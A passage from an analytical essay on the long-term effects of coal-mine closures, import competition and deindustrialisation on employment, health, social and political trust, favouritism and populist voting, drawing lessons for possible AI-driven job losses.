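The coalfields' unemployment rate is slightly below the national rate, but their employment rate is almost three percentage points lower. Fothergill and colleagues calculate that another 90,000 coalfield residents would need jobs to close that gap. More coalfield residents are economically inactive, meaning neither working nor looking for work, and long-term sickness accounts for nearly all of the difference from the national rate. This suggests that the shift from unemployment to sickness benefits has continued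 beyond the miners who lost their jobs, because people in poor health are still the last to be hired where jobs are scarce.

A gap of three points is modest, though, for places that lost their main industry, and the large regional cities also have high rates of sickness and inactivity. The economist Ormerod argues that mining areas were not permanently devastated. Miners once held 41% of the jobs in Easington, on the Durham coast, yet the number of jobs there was later only 9% below its 1983 level. In North West Leicestershire and South Staffordshire, the number of jobs was about 40% above its 1983 level.

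But counting jobs does not show who has them or what they pay. In the pit village of Easington, 27% of working-age people were on out-of-work benefits in 2023, twice the national share. Beatty, Fothergill and Powell (2007), in *Twenty years on*, found that men's employment had recovered strongly by 2004 but that hidden unemployment continued.

Coalfield jobs rose by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022, but 40,000 to 50,000 of these may be self-employed people whom a change in tax rules reclassified as employees. Warehouses now employ 176,000 people in the coalfields, almost as many as the coal industry did just before the strike. Many of the warehouses are on old colliery sites near motorways, so Yorkshire has nearly 60,000 of these jobs and the South Wales coalfield only about 6,000.

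Many of the new jobs are physically demanding, with irregular shifts, and older residents in poor health often avoid them. Employers have hired migrants instead. In the English and Welsh coalfields, the number of working-age residents born abroad grew by 104,000 between 2011 and 2021, equal to about half the growth in jobs. The migrants did not necessarily take jobs from local people, since some of the warehouses might not have opened without migrant workers. But the total growth in jobs clearly overstates the benefit to existing residents.

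### Who left American coal country

American coal mining employed 234,000 people in 1979, 136,000 in 1990 and 51,000 in 2019. Hanson examined how this affected commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. He compared zones highly exposed to coal's decline with the median zone, which had almost no coal jobs, and adjusted for other causes of decline, such as competition from Chinese factories.

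Employment rates and pay fell in the exposed zones and stayed low for at least twenty years. People left, as economists would predict, but the working-age population did not fall substantially until the 2000s and 2010s. The employment gap then narrowed, even though coal jobs were disappearing quickly again.

Hanson thinks the gap in employment rates may have narrowed because people moved away. If so, the employment rate recovered partly because fewer people needed jobs. This is uncertain, because most of those who left were younger and better educated and might have found work had they stayed.

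The official unemployment rate would not have shown most of this. *Spatial-temporal dynamics of employment shocks in declining coal mining regions* (2022) examines American mine closures between 2002 and 2019. Each closure raised a county's unemployment rate by about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly four times that when effects on neighbouring counties were included. The increase faded within two or three years but, as in Kosovo, that does not necessarily mean people had found work.

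The departures left communities that Hanson describes as smaller, older and sicker, with much lower earnings. Few people used retraining programmes. Public spending on education and training rose no more in coal areas than elsewhere, while payments for health care grew far more.

According to Hanson, by 2019 government transfers as a share of local income had risen 40 percentage points more in the exposed zones than in the median zone. Almost all of the difference came from Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. A larger rise in the exposed zones is credible, but a gap of this size is hard to believe, because these two programmes alone would have to equal about two-fifths of all local income. Some of the increase must also come from young workers leaving, rather than from worse health among the people who stayed.

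British coalfields show a milder version of the same pattern. People aged 16 to 34 make up 22% of the population there, compared with 32% in the large regional cities, partly because young people leave for university and don't come back. According to the Economics Observatory, most moves within Britain after local job losses have been over short distances, and better-off, more educated people have been more likely to move.

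This kind of migration helps those who leave but makes recovery harder for the town. The council has fewer taxpayers and more residents who need care, and shops have fewer customers. Falling house prices make it cheaper to stay but leave homeowners with less to borrow against to start a business. Employers looking for graduates have another reason to go elsewhere.

### When jobs return for other people

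The effects on workers and on places are easier to separate in the case of Chinese import competition after 2000. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses American records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to compare areas whose industries faced more Chinese competition with areas whose industries faced less.

The exposed areas never regained the factory jobs they lost. After 2010, growth in other sectors more than made up for the losses, and by 2019 total employment had grown more than in less exposed areas. But the employment rate had also fallen more than in those areas.

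Suppose that 700 of a town's 1,000 working-age residents have jobs, and a factory employing 100 of them closes. Sixty of these workers find other jobs and 40 do not. Later, 150 working-age newcomers arrive and 120 of them get jobs. The town now has 780 people in work, up from 700, but its employment rate has dropped from 70% to 68%, and the 40 former factory workers are still jobless.

In the exposed areas, the recovery came mainly from young people starting their first jobs and from immigrants, and former factory workers contributed little. All of the extra growth was in industries that pay relatively little for the kind of workers they employ, such as shops, restaurants and care. The former factory workers mostly stayed in the labour market, but Autor and colleagues found that they did not fully recover their lost earnings.

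These workers also became less likely to move. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, the share who had a job in a different area by 2019 was 1.6 percentage points lower in substantially more exposed areas than elsewhere. The share working outside manufacturing in the same area was 2.5 points higher. The effects look small because they are averages for all of these workers, including those whose factories survived.

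So a place can recover without its displaced workers recovering. The reverse is also possible. A young miner who leaves Appalachia may do well in another state, while the departure makes the old town's figures worse. If AI eliminated many office jobs, a city could regain its earlier level of employment within a decade by attracting new firms and graduates, while the workers who lost those jobs remained worse off.

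### Women, children and lost comradeship

Women in the British coalfields lost work even though few of them had been miners. The Economics Observatory describes research showing that men who lost industrial jobs displaced women from other manufacturing jobs. Competition for the remaining jobs later pushed more women in poor health onto sickness benefits too. In the long run, more coalfield women entered paid work, as women did across Britain.

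In the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, women filled about three-quarters of the additional jobs, many of them in schools, health care and shops. Autor and colleagues found that immigrants accounted for the entire increase among adult women who had not been working in 2000. The other new workers were mainly young women, both immigrants and American-born Hispanics. The jobs therefore did not generally go to wives whose husbands had lost factory work, and they did little to replace those families' lost wages.

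Children suffered too. According to the Economics Observatory, researchers followed British children born while coal mining was shrinking. Those who grew up in the areas most exposed to the decline became shorter adults and had worse physical and mental health throughout their lives. They had been about as healthy at birth as the children in the comparison group, so inherited poor health probably doesn't explain the difference. Their own children also seem to have been less healthy at birth. In the United States, Autor and colleagues cite evidence that import competition left more children in poverty and in single-parent households.

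The evidence on schooling is more hopeful. As coal jobs disappeared, a relatively larger share of men stayed in education beyond the legal minimum, presumably because leaving early no longer led to a well-paid job in the pit. Exam results in coalfield areas are now only slightly below the English average. The low share of graduates seems to be mainly due to successful pupils moving away, so many children there may have reasonable prospects if they are willing to leave.

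Many miners also lost a way of life. In Planet Radio's *Ex miner claims Whitehaven's 'soul' could return with opening of new mine* (2024), a former miner hoped a new pit would restore something the Cumbrian town had lost. West Cumbria was the only British coalfield where the number of jobs fell between 2012 and 2022, so he may have been thinking of wages as well as identity. One man's comment, made during a dispute over a new mine, can't show how common the feeling is, but it resembles what Hungarian factory workers told interviewers. The Economics Observatory also notes that the new jobs did not always replace the social ties of the old ones. A warehouse with irregular shifts and no union gives people fewer chances to form such ties.

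### Older, specialised workers in isolated towns

Miners are often described as ageing men with a single skill, living in places with no other employer, and each part of that description is only partly right. To the extent that it is right, coal may exaggerate what AI would do.

Moving was harder for older miners, and they and less educated miners were especially likely to stay. But the miners in Rud and colleagues' study were about 41 on average when they lost their jobs, so large, lasting losses also affected people with more than twenty years of working life ahead of them.

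Specialised skills probably explain part of the difference between miners' losses and those of other displaced workers, but how an industry cuts jobs seems to matter too. British dockworkers also did specialised manual work, and many lost their jobs when ports switched to shipping containers in the 1960s. The Economics Observatory reports that they suffered no lasting harm to employment or health, perhaps because their unions had won long-term guarantees against redundancy.

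Isolation is the hardest of the three to judge, because two remote villages had very different outcomes. Maerdy, at the head of a Welsh valley 25 miles from Cardiff, lost its pit in 1990. Only 53% of its working-age residents have jobs, and 38% are on out-of-work benefits. Aylesham, in the Kent countryside, lost its pit in 1987 but has an employment rate of 76%, above the average for England and Wales.

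Fothergill and colleagues think Aylesham recovered because Kent had only four pits, so the surrounding towns still had jobs. In South Wales, many towns lost their pits, and miners from all of them were looking for work at the same time. Newcomers may also have improved Aylesham's figures without helping its former miners. Even so, the contrast suggests that being remote did less damage than losing jobs across the whole area at once.

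Office workers displaced by AI in a large city would be closer to Aylesham's position, unless most kinds of office work shrank at the same time.

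## What long joblessness does to trust

Former miners and factory workers missed the comradeship of their old jobs, but losing touch with colleagues doesn't necessarily make people trust strangers less. Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted, which is different from trust in institutions such as parliament and the courts. Losing a job seems to lower social trust a little, sometimes for years, while rising regional unemployment mainly lowers trust in politicians and parliaments. In Bosnia, many people also believe that success depends on connections, which gives them a reason to rely on their own circle and distrust everyone else.

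### Social trust before and after a layoff

*The redundancy trauma* (Laurence, 2015) followed British adults from age 33 in 1991 to age 50 in 2008 and compared their trust in others before and after any layoffs. People who had been laid off were 5% less likely to trust others at 50, after adjustments for education, social class and type of work.

People laid off only between the ages of 33 and 41 were as distrustful at 50 as those laid off later. The loss of trust therefore lasted at least nine years, and finding new work did not remove it. Laurence (2014) reports in *(Dis)Placing Trust* that worse health, lower mental wellbeing and a weaker sense of control did not explain the effect. It depended more on how central work was to people's identity, and those for whom it was most central were nearly 9% less likely to trust others. Pacific Standard's *Another Casualty of the Great Recession*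 reports no effect among people with no emotional attachment to work.

Layoffs explain little of this generation's decline in trust, however. The share who thought most people could be trusted fell from 69% to 54%, far more than an effect of this size could produce. Because the measurements were so far apart, the study also can't rule out that some other misfortune, such as a divorce, made people both less trusting and more likely to lose their jobs.

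Studies in other countries also find small effects. *Lost job, lost trust?* (Friehe and Marcus, 2021) found that involuntary job loss in Germany lowered trust by about 9% of a standard deviation over five years. If trust follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. *Experiences matter*, which followed Americans between 2006 and 2014, also found that job loss affected social trust.

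Not every study finds lasting damage. *How persistent is generalised trust* examined a large British survey and found that people's trust usually returns to its long-term level after a change. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found no loss of trust among people who had lost work by May 2020, possibly because they expected to get their jobs back. There is therefore good evidence that joblessness slightly lowers trust on average, but not that the loss is permanent.

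### Clubs and volunteering

Displaced workers also take part less in organised social life. *Job Displacement and Social Participation*, which used more than 45 years of interviews from Wisconsin, found that workers who lost jobs in their prime earning years were less likely to take part in social activities for a long time afterwards. Lower income and worse mental health explained very little of the drop. Workers displaced shortly before retirement showed no such drop, which fits the German evidence that people near pension age can leave work without losing status.

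In Britain, volunteering through organisations fell in 2009 to its lowest level since 2000, and Laurence reports that everyday help between friends and neighbours fell steeply too. The timing suggests that the recession caused both declines, but it doesn't show that the people who lost jobs were the ones who stopped helping.

In the American study, changes in social ties made no difference to trust, which is evidence against the idea that people become distrustful because they stop meeting others. Getting unemployed people into clubs may be good for them in other ways, but it probably won't restore their trust in strangers.

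### Unemployment in youth

Early unemployment seems to do the most lasting damage to trust. In *Scarred for Life?*, Mewes (2021) used a Swiss survey that follows households over time and found that a first spell of unemployment lowered trust most in adolescence, less between ages 20 and 30, and not at all after that. Trust recovered only partly when people found new jobs. In *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, Mewes and Saaranen (2025) analysed the same survey from 2002 to 2023 and found that the effect grew with the number and length of spells.

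The Swiss results conflict with Laurence's British study, whose subjects were all over 33 when they lost their jobs. This is possibly because Laurence studied layoffs, while the Swiss research counted any unemployment, including looking for work after finishing school. Young people are probably more vulnerable, but the British result is a reason not to assume that older workers are immune.

Mewes found lasting effects on trust mainly in Protestant regions. A stronger work norm there could explain this, though Mewes does not know whether the cause is religion itself or institutions that developed alongside it.

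### Trust in parliaments and politicians

Unemployed people trust political institutions less than employed people do. Giustozzi and Gangl (2021), in *Unemployment and political trust across 24 Western democracies*, compared 188,497 working-age people surveyed between 2002 and 2017. The table shows how much less likely each group was than employed people with no recent unemployment to have at least some trust in parliament.

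| Group | Gap in percentage points | Gap after adjusting for household finances |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Employed, but recently unemployed | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Inactive | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Money explains more than half of the gap for people who are unemployed now, but only about a third for those who have found work again. This gives some support to both Fryer and Jahoda.

The gap in trust between unemployed and employed people was about three times as large in Norway, where benefits are generous, as in Greece, where they are not. Giustozzi and Gangl suggest that people in generous welfare states expect more from government and resent intrusive checks or stigma when they claim benefits. But generous benefits do not appear to lower trust overall. Countries with better income protection have more trust in parliament, and nearly 90% of Danes have at least some, compared with under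 25% of Bulgarians. A gap of several points would still leave unemployed Danes far more trusting than Bulgarians with jobs.

These surveys interviewed different people each time, so people who already distrusted parliament may have been more likely to lose their jobs. *Unemployment, Trust in Government, and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Bauer 2018) tested this by following the same people over time in Switzerland and the Netherlands. Their life satisfaction changed when they became unemployed, but their trust in government hardly changed. Much of the gap in trust between unemployed and employed people may therefore have existed before anyone lost a job.

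#### When the state closes the factory

People may blame the government more when it is directly responsible for the job losses. After communist rule ended in East Germany, a public agency called the Treuhand took over about 12,000 state firms and sold or closed them within four and a half years. An estimated 2.5 to 3 million jobs disappeared, in a workforce of 8.5 million.

*Trust we lost* (Kellermann, 2022) compared East Germans who lost jobs through layoffs or closures in that period with those who did not. The displaced workers were 7 percentage points less likely to say that people can be trusted and about 3 points less likely to be interested in politics. The gap in trust was visible in 2003 and 2008 but not in 2013 or 2018, and it came mainly from people who had stayed in the East.

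The survey didn't measure trust before the layoffs, so some of the 7-point difference may have existed already. The evidence on political interest is better, because some East Germans joined the survey before losing their jobs, and their interest fell afterwards. West Germans who lost jobs in the same years showed no such fall. This suggests that the effect depends on whom people hold responsible, though East Germans were also living through the end of their country. Responsibility could matter for AI-driven job loss too if governments visibly replaced their own staff or paid companies to automate.

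### One's own job and the region's jobs

High unemployment in a region can affect trust even among people who have never been out of work. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017) tracked European regions through the recession that began in 2008. Where unemployment rose 5 percentage points more than in other regions in the same part of Europe, trust in politicians and parliaments fell about 1.5 points more. Social trust fell only about half a point more, which could be due to chance. Trust in the police did not fall.

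Long-lasting unemployment may affect trust differently from a short-term rise. Azzollini (2023), in *Scar effects of unemployment on generalised social trust*, studied up to 227 regions in 29 countries between 2008 and 2018. According to the University of Oxford's summary, short-term rises in unemployment had no effect on social trust, but people were consistently less trusting in regions where average unemployment over the decade was high.

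Azzollini also found that people who had been unemployed were less trusting than others in regions with low unemployment, but found no significant difference in regions with high unemployment. As with life satisfaction, the gap can close because everyone else is also worse off, so unemployed people in high-unemployment regions may still have been doing badly.

Mewes found a similar pattern in Switzerland and infers that a rapid rise in unemployment should not reduce social trust overall. Evidence from the European regions supports this inference for a recession lasting a few years, but not for a shortage of jobs lasting decades.

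### Jobs as favours

Long joblessness can also damage trust by making connections more important for getting a job. Suppose 12 equally qualified people apply for 10 jobs and the employer picks at random. Each has an 83% chance, so a friend who can guarantee a job adds only 17 percentage points. If 60 people apply for the same 10 jobs, the chance falls to 17% and the same favour adds 83 points. Favouritism also does the employer less harm, because 60 applicants are more likely to include a competent cousin or party member. The 50 people turned down may conclude that strangers don't treat them fairly and that they too will need a patron next time.

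Brkovic's *Managing Ambiguity* shows how favours worked in the welfare system of one Bosnian town. Residents relied on *veze* (connections) and *štele* (connections that someone had to arrange). It was often unclear which public or private body, if any, was responsible for helping. A parent who needed support for a disabled child, for example, might do better by asking a relative who knew an official than by filling in a form.

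Brković argues that vague responsibilities under the welfare reforms encouraged people to use connections, and that these favours were not a relic of a backward past. The circles were not simply ethnic. Allegra Lab's *Managing Ambiguity*, a review of the book, concludes from it that ethnicity is not the most important social division in a post-war society. This research is about welfare rather than hiring, but in both, officials or managers can choose whom to help.

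Many people in Bosnia, North Macedonia and Albania believe that connections decide who gets ahead. For the *Life in Transition Survey III* (2016), the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank asked 51,000 households in 34 countries what matters most for success in life. In Bosnia, 45% chose political connections, according to BiznisInfo. SeeNews reports 46% for North Macedonia, where only 34% chose effort and hard work. Tirana Times' *One out of two Albanians believe political connections are key to success* gives 43% for Albania.

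The question was about success in general, so the answers don't measure how many jobs went to people with connections. Someone who failed to get a job may also prefer to blame connections than accept a less flattering explanation. But the teenagers in Bijelo Brdo gave the same reason for seeing little point in qualifications.

#### Closer inside, more distant outside

Connections take work to maintain. Efendic and Ledeneva, in *Modelling the costs of informal networking*, estimated that people in the Western Balkans spent the equivalent of €100 on them, against an average monthly income of €250. Most of that was the value of their time, and the cost was higher for larger networks built on close ties. People probably enjoyed some of that time, such as having coffee with a cousin. But anyone who depends on a few people for a job has good reason to put them first.

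Hardship can strengthen trust within a person's own circle while weakening trust in people outside it. *Do Economic Crises Always Undermine Trust in Others?* compared people who said an economic crisis had pushed them down the social ladder with people who had kept or improved their position. Those who had fallen scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on trust in people in general, and higher by about the same amount on interpersonal trust. The study compared different people at one time and did not measure favouritism in hiring, so it does not show that favouritism caused these differences.

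### Whether distrust comes first

Low trust could also cause joblessness. Investors avoid places where contracts depend on personal connections, and corrupt officials can drive honest firms away. War destroys jobs and might destroy trust as well.

Algan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of unemployment on political trust by comparing regions that had relied on construction to different degrees before 2008. Regions that had relied on it heavily lost more jobs in the crash, for reasons that had little to do with how much people trusted parliament, and political trust also fell more there. This is good evidence that rising unemployment lowers trust in politicians, although a housing crash could also have angered people who still had jobs.

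The link between long-term unemployment and low social trust is less certain. The regions in Azzollini's study differed in many lasting ways, and bad government could have caused both the unemployment and the low trust. The absence of any short-term effect fits that explanation, but it also fits unemployment damaging trust over decades. A recent Bosnian poll, reported in bne IntelliNews' *Bosnians lose faith in government but support for EU membership stays strong*, links perceived corruption, falling trust in institutions and pessimism about the future, but doesn't show which came first.

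Bosnia's war doesn't automatically explain low trust among Bosnians. *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees, found that they were about 1.5% more likely to trust others for each additional type of violent event they had experienced. This may be because strangers had helped them, or because more trusting people were more likely to escape.

Nobody has shown that job scarcity created the culture of favours. If it did, favouritism should weaken as jobs become easier to find. But the EBRD's *Life in Transition IV* (2024) found that people across the bank's regions still doubted the value of hard work, even though labour markets had tightened. Either such beliefs outlast the job scarcity that produced them, or job scarcity was never the main cause.

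### Handing out scarce jobs and payments

An AI transition that leaves most adults in work would probably reduce trust only slightly. Unemployed young people are the main concern, especially if AI keeps cutting entry-level hiring. A graduate who takes a shop job instead of being unemployed may avoid most of this loss of trust, because Mewes found that being unemployed mattered more than losing a job. Older workers may suffer less if work becomes less important to people's identity, but that change is not close. In a recent American poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

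If jobs became scarce for decades, the way governments and employers handed them out would matter much more. Suppose a town has 5,000 people without work and the government funds 500 jobs. If the mayor's office chooses who gets them, families will want a friend in the mayor's party, and those who miss out will suspect favouritism even when there was none. A public lottery, or a published rule such as giving the jobs to those who have waited longest, would still leave 4,500 people without work, but nobody would need political connections to get a job. The Marienthal job guarantee avoided the problem by being open to everyone who had been unemployed for nine months.

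A hardship fund with vague criteria gives officials much more to trade for loyalty than a basic income that the law guarantees to every adult, even if both pay out the same amount. *Three Worlds of Trust*, a project report from the research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, presents some evidence that social trust responds to welfare reform, based on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010.

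A legal right is not enough if nobody knows which office must honour it, as in Brković's town. Claimants would need a named authority, a deadline and somewhere to appeal. Strict rules can also do harm if they come with constant checks on whether people deserve the money. Such checks may be part of why unemployed people in generous welfare states distrust parliament. An unconditional payment avoids them, but a rule-based job programme still has to decide who is unemployed and who has refused a reasonable offer.

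## What long joblessness does to politics

In places with long joblessness, people who lost their jobs have withdrawn from politics, protested in the streets, or voted for parties that promise to throw out the old elite. Unemployed people mostly withdraw. Protest is more likely when many people lose their jobs together and blame the same officials. The radical right, meaning nationalist parties that oppose immigration and established elites, also gains votes from people who still have jobs but fear losing their position. Its gains often come many years after the jobs have gone.

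### Withdrawal

Most families in Marienthal became resigned rather than rebellious, and later evidence also suggests that job loss discourages people from taking part in politics. Kellermann found that East Germans who lost their jobs after 1990 became less interested in politics. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that Western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

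Turnout can rise in a region with high unemployment even if unemployed people vote less, because worried people with jobs greatly outnumber them. *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (Burden and Wichowsky, 2014) found that turnout in the United States was higher where unemployment was higher. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 voters lose their jobs and their turnout falls by 10 percentage points, so the town loses five votes. If turnout among the other 950 rises by just over half a percentage point, the town casts as many votes as before.

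People who withdraw from politics are not always apathetic. For *Politics of Impasse*, Kurtović (2012) spent more than two years doing fieldwork in three Bosnian cities and towns, trying to explain why people so dissatisfied with their politicians did not mobilise. She concluded that many had good reason to be sceptical, because they knew how little political action could change. People who stay at home for this reason may act quickly if change starts to look possible, as many Bosnians did in 2014.

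### Bosnia's protests of 2014

In February 2014, workers who had lost their jobs at several factories gathered outside the cantonal government building in Tuzla, an industrial city in north-eastern Bosnia. Their firms, including the detergent maker Dita and the furniture maker Konjuh, had been privatised, had stopped paying wages and insurance contributions, and had then collapsed. The workers wanted their back pay, health cover and pension credits, and an investigation into the privatisations.

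Protesters clashed with the police, and several days of rioting followed. The unrest spread to many other towns, mainly in the Federation, the larger of Bosnia's two units (Stubbs, *Liminal Temporalities of Hope in Bosnia-Herzegovina*). Protesters set fire to government buildings in Tuzla, Sarajevo and elsewhere, and four cantonal governments resigned.

The Tuzla workers were better placed to organise than the young men Hromadzic met on the village bench, because they knew each other, had lost the same things at the same time, and could name the officials who had let it happen. People who have never had a job have no former colleagues to organise with and no employer who owes them money.

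Citizens then held open assemblies, known as plenums, where anyone could speak and vote. The plenums called for cantonal governments made up of non-party experts, a review of the privatisations, and lower pay for politicians. They also demanded an end to "white bread", the salary that officials could keep drawing for up to a year after leaving office. Tuzla's cantonal assembly agreed to this last demand.

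The movement faded within months, probably in part because no single government could meet its demands. Stubbs counts some 140 ministries across Bosnia, so a canton's cabinet could resign without changing much. Severe floods in May drew many activists into relief work. The plenums didn't put up candidates, and the established nationalist parties again did well in that October's elections. Few people joined the protests in Republika Srpska, Bosnia's Serb-majority unit, where leaders portrayed the protests as a threat to the unit.

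The protests won resignations and ended a privilege, but they could not create jobs. Stubbs notes that the plenums remain an example for activists across the former Yugoslavia.

### Imports, robots and the radical right

Regions with declining industries often vote for the radical right, but their residents also tend to be older and less educated, which could explain their votes. Researchers therefore look for job losses with causes outside the region. For example, when China's furniture exports surged worldwide, towns that already made furniture lost more jobs than towns that made aircraft parts, whatever their politics.

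*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) applied this method to elections in fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. The radical right won about 1.7 percentage points more of the vote where the import shock was one standard deviation larger, which is roughly a typical difference between regions. Its average share was about 5%, so this was a large relative gain.

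Robots seem to have a similar effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in thirteen Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure, because someone who has already left a car factory for a warehouse would appear unaffected. The researchers therefore combined three things:

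- the occupations that a similar person would probably have had before automation;
- how easily machines can do the work in each of those occupations;
- how fast the voter's country was adopting robots at the time.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says automation is only one of many causes. He suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why discontented workers turned right rather than left.

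Voters in regions that lost jobs have turned to different parties, not only those on the right. In the United States, areas hurt by imports favoured the Democrats in presidential elections before 2012 and the Republicans later. In Italy, the anti-establishment Five Star Movement won over many voters who had been harmed by trade and had previously backed the radical right. Economic loss may make people want a change, but the parties on offer affect which change they choose.

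### Why a few points matter

Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 by less than one percentage point each. Autor and colleagues calculated soon afterwards that the Democrats would have won all three states, and the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) reached the same conclusion about robots. Both can be right, because removing any one of several causes could have changed the winner of such a close election. Neither calculation shows that imports or robots explain most of Trump's votes.

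Scheiring's team pooled 36 studies that try to isolate the effect of economic insecurity on populism, meaning politics that sets "the people" against a corrupt elite. Every study found some effect, and a recurring estimate was that insecurity explained about a third of recent rises in populist support. If a party grew from 6% to 15% of the vote, for example, insecurity would account for three of the nine added points, and the other 12 of the party's 15 points would need a different explanation.

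The evidence is not uniform. Of the 144 estimates in the 36 studies, 96 were positive and statistically significant, 41 showed no clear effect and 7 went the other way. The critical essay *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* points out that the results are weakest for the causes people mention most. Only 28 of 47 estimates for import competition were clearly positive, as were 24 of 42 for labour market insecurity. Public spending cuts had more consistent effects.

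Researchers are also more likely to publish striking results, and correcting for this reduced the average correlation from 0.058 to 0.016. These figures don't convert directly into votes, but they suggest that the true effect is well below a third of the rise. The essay adds that people's sense of hardship may reflect the tone of media coverage more than their own circumstances. This is a fair criticism of surveys that ask people how they feel, but not of the import studies, which measure trade.

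### Culture and economic loss

The main rival explanation is that people support the radical right for cultural reasons, because they feel that immigration and liberal values are pushing them aside. Diana Mutz found that fear of losing status predicted support for Trump in 2016 better than personal financial trouble did. Many radical-right voters have never lost a job, which also counts against a simple economic explanation.

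The best reply is that economic loss can strengthen cultural resentment. Rodrik (2021) reviews the research on globalisation and concludes that economic shocks often increase support for populists through culture and identity. Six of the studies that Scheiring's team reviewed support this. In one experiment, Rhodes-Purdy and colleagues found that economic decline made people angry and that this anger increased their cultural discontent.

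Identity also affects how people respond to the same loss. Baccini and Weymouth found that deindustrialisation moved white Americans towards Trump in 2016 and non-white Americans towards the Democrats. Neither factory closures nor voters' existing attitudes can alone explain both why votes changed where factories closed and why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

Much of the political change may also come from parties appealing more to attitudes voters already hold. *The Backlash Against Globalization* (Walter, 2021) finds that politics changed when politicians made globalisation a major issue, without a large swing in public opinion against it. This could explain why decades sometimes pass between job losses and political upheaval.

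### Three delayed reactions

| Place | Main job losses | Later political turn | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 1990–94 | The radical-right AfD comes first in all five eastern states, 2025 | Large transfers from the west; young people leave; many refugees arrive in 2015 |
| Hungary | 1989–95 | Viktor Orbán's party wins two-thirds of seats, 2010 | Three Socialist election victories; financial crisis |
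| Coalfields in England and Wales | 1985–94 | Most vote to leave the EU, 2016 | Rise in sickness benefits; migration from Eastern Europe; spending cuts |

#### East Germany

East Germany is the strongest evidence against the view that generous payments would prevent a backlash against AI. After the Treuhand privatization agency sold or closed the state firms, western taxpayers spent well over a trillion euros on pensions, benefits and new infrastructure in the east. Yet in the 2025 federal election, the AfD won between 32% and 39% of the vote in each of the five eastern states, compared with 21% nationally.

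One interpretation is that East Germans received money but not work or a say in what happened to them. West Germans held most of the senior posts at the Treuhand, and East Germans bought only about 5% of the firms it sold. An East German could be better off than before and still feel that outsiders had taken over.

This is plausible, but several facts complicate it. The AfD did not exist until 2013. For two decades before that, much of the protest vote in the east went to the successor of the old communist party, which won more than a quarter of eastern votes in 2009. Kellermann found a gap in trust between displaced workers and other East Germans, but it had disappeared by 2013, just before the AfD began to grow. The AfD is also not strongest among those who lost their careers to the Treuhand. In Thuringia's 2024 election, about 38% of voters under 25 voted for it, and it did worst among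 people over 70, who were at least 36 when Germany reunified.

Younger people may have inherited their parents' resentment, or may dislike living in towns that so many others have left. But the AfD also campaigns against immigration, and its support grew quickly after the refugees arrived in 2015. The transfers may well have prevented something worse, but no comparison shows how East Germans would have voted without them.

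*It's Not about the Money* (Crescenzi et al., 2020), a British study, is a better test of whether money without work is enough. Before the EU referendum, some poor areas received far more EU funding than others just across an administrative boundary. The extra funding reduced the vote to leave only where the local job market had also improved. This supports the idea that people judge aid partly by whether it brings jobs, though EU grants to projects are very different from a monthly payment to each person.

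Giving workers a say in how job losses are handled may also matter. In Spain, the governing party gained votes in mining areas after it negotiated mine closures with the unions.

#### Hungary

Unlike Germany, Hungary had no rich western half to pay for its losses, and it also turned to a nationalist leader. But the factory closures can't have caused this by themselves, since Hungarians elected Socialist-led governments in 1994, 2002 and 2006, and Orbán won his two-thirds majority about fifteen years after the worst job losses.

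The 2008 financial crisis is a more immediate cause. Many Hungarians had borrowed in foreign currencies, and their repayments jumped when the forint fell. Gyöngyösi and Verner found that these debts increased support for right-wing populists. Guiso and colleagues found that import competition was associated with less populist voting in European countries outside the euro. The lost factories may still have mattered, because families who had used up their savings in the 1990s were less able to cope with another shock, and the Socialists had disappointed many workers who once supported them.

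#### The British coalfields

In the 2016 referendum, 52% of British voters chose to leave the EU. The Leave vote was about 71% in Mansfield and Bolsover, both in the old East Midlands coalfield, and 68% in Barnsley in Yorkshire. Colantone and Stanig found that a one-standard-deviation larger shock from Chinese imports raised the Leave vote by about two points, and Remain would have won narrowly if two in every hundred voters had switched from Leave to Remain.

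Lost mines explain only part of the Leave vote. The highest Leave share, 76%, was in Boston, a farming district that never mined coal but had received many migrants from Eastern Europe. Every council area in Scotland voted to remain, including old coalfields such as Fife. Scottish voters unhappy with the government in London could already support the Scottish National Party, which campaigned for Remain. As in Italy and the United States, similar losses had different political results, depending on which parties and causes voters could support.

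### Fear of AI at the polls

So far, AI seems to have affected elections mainly through a hiring boom. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand for AI workers, about 0.1% of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers think that moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated people who lean left.

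The effect is surprisingly large for such a small share of vacancies. The president was a Democrat, so voters may have been rewarding the party in office rather than favoring the left. If so, the same voters could turn against a government of any party when AI starts to destroy local jobs.

European studies of people in occupations exposed to automation have produced conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found that greater exposure was associated with more support for the radical right across 26 countries. In newer data from Western Europe, greater exposure is associated with support for the mainstream right and less support for populists.

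#### Whom people blame

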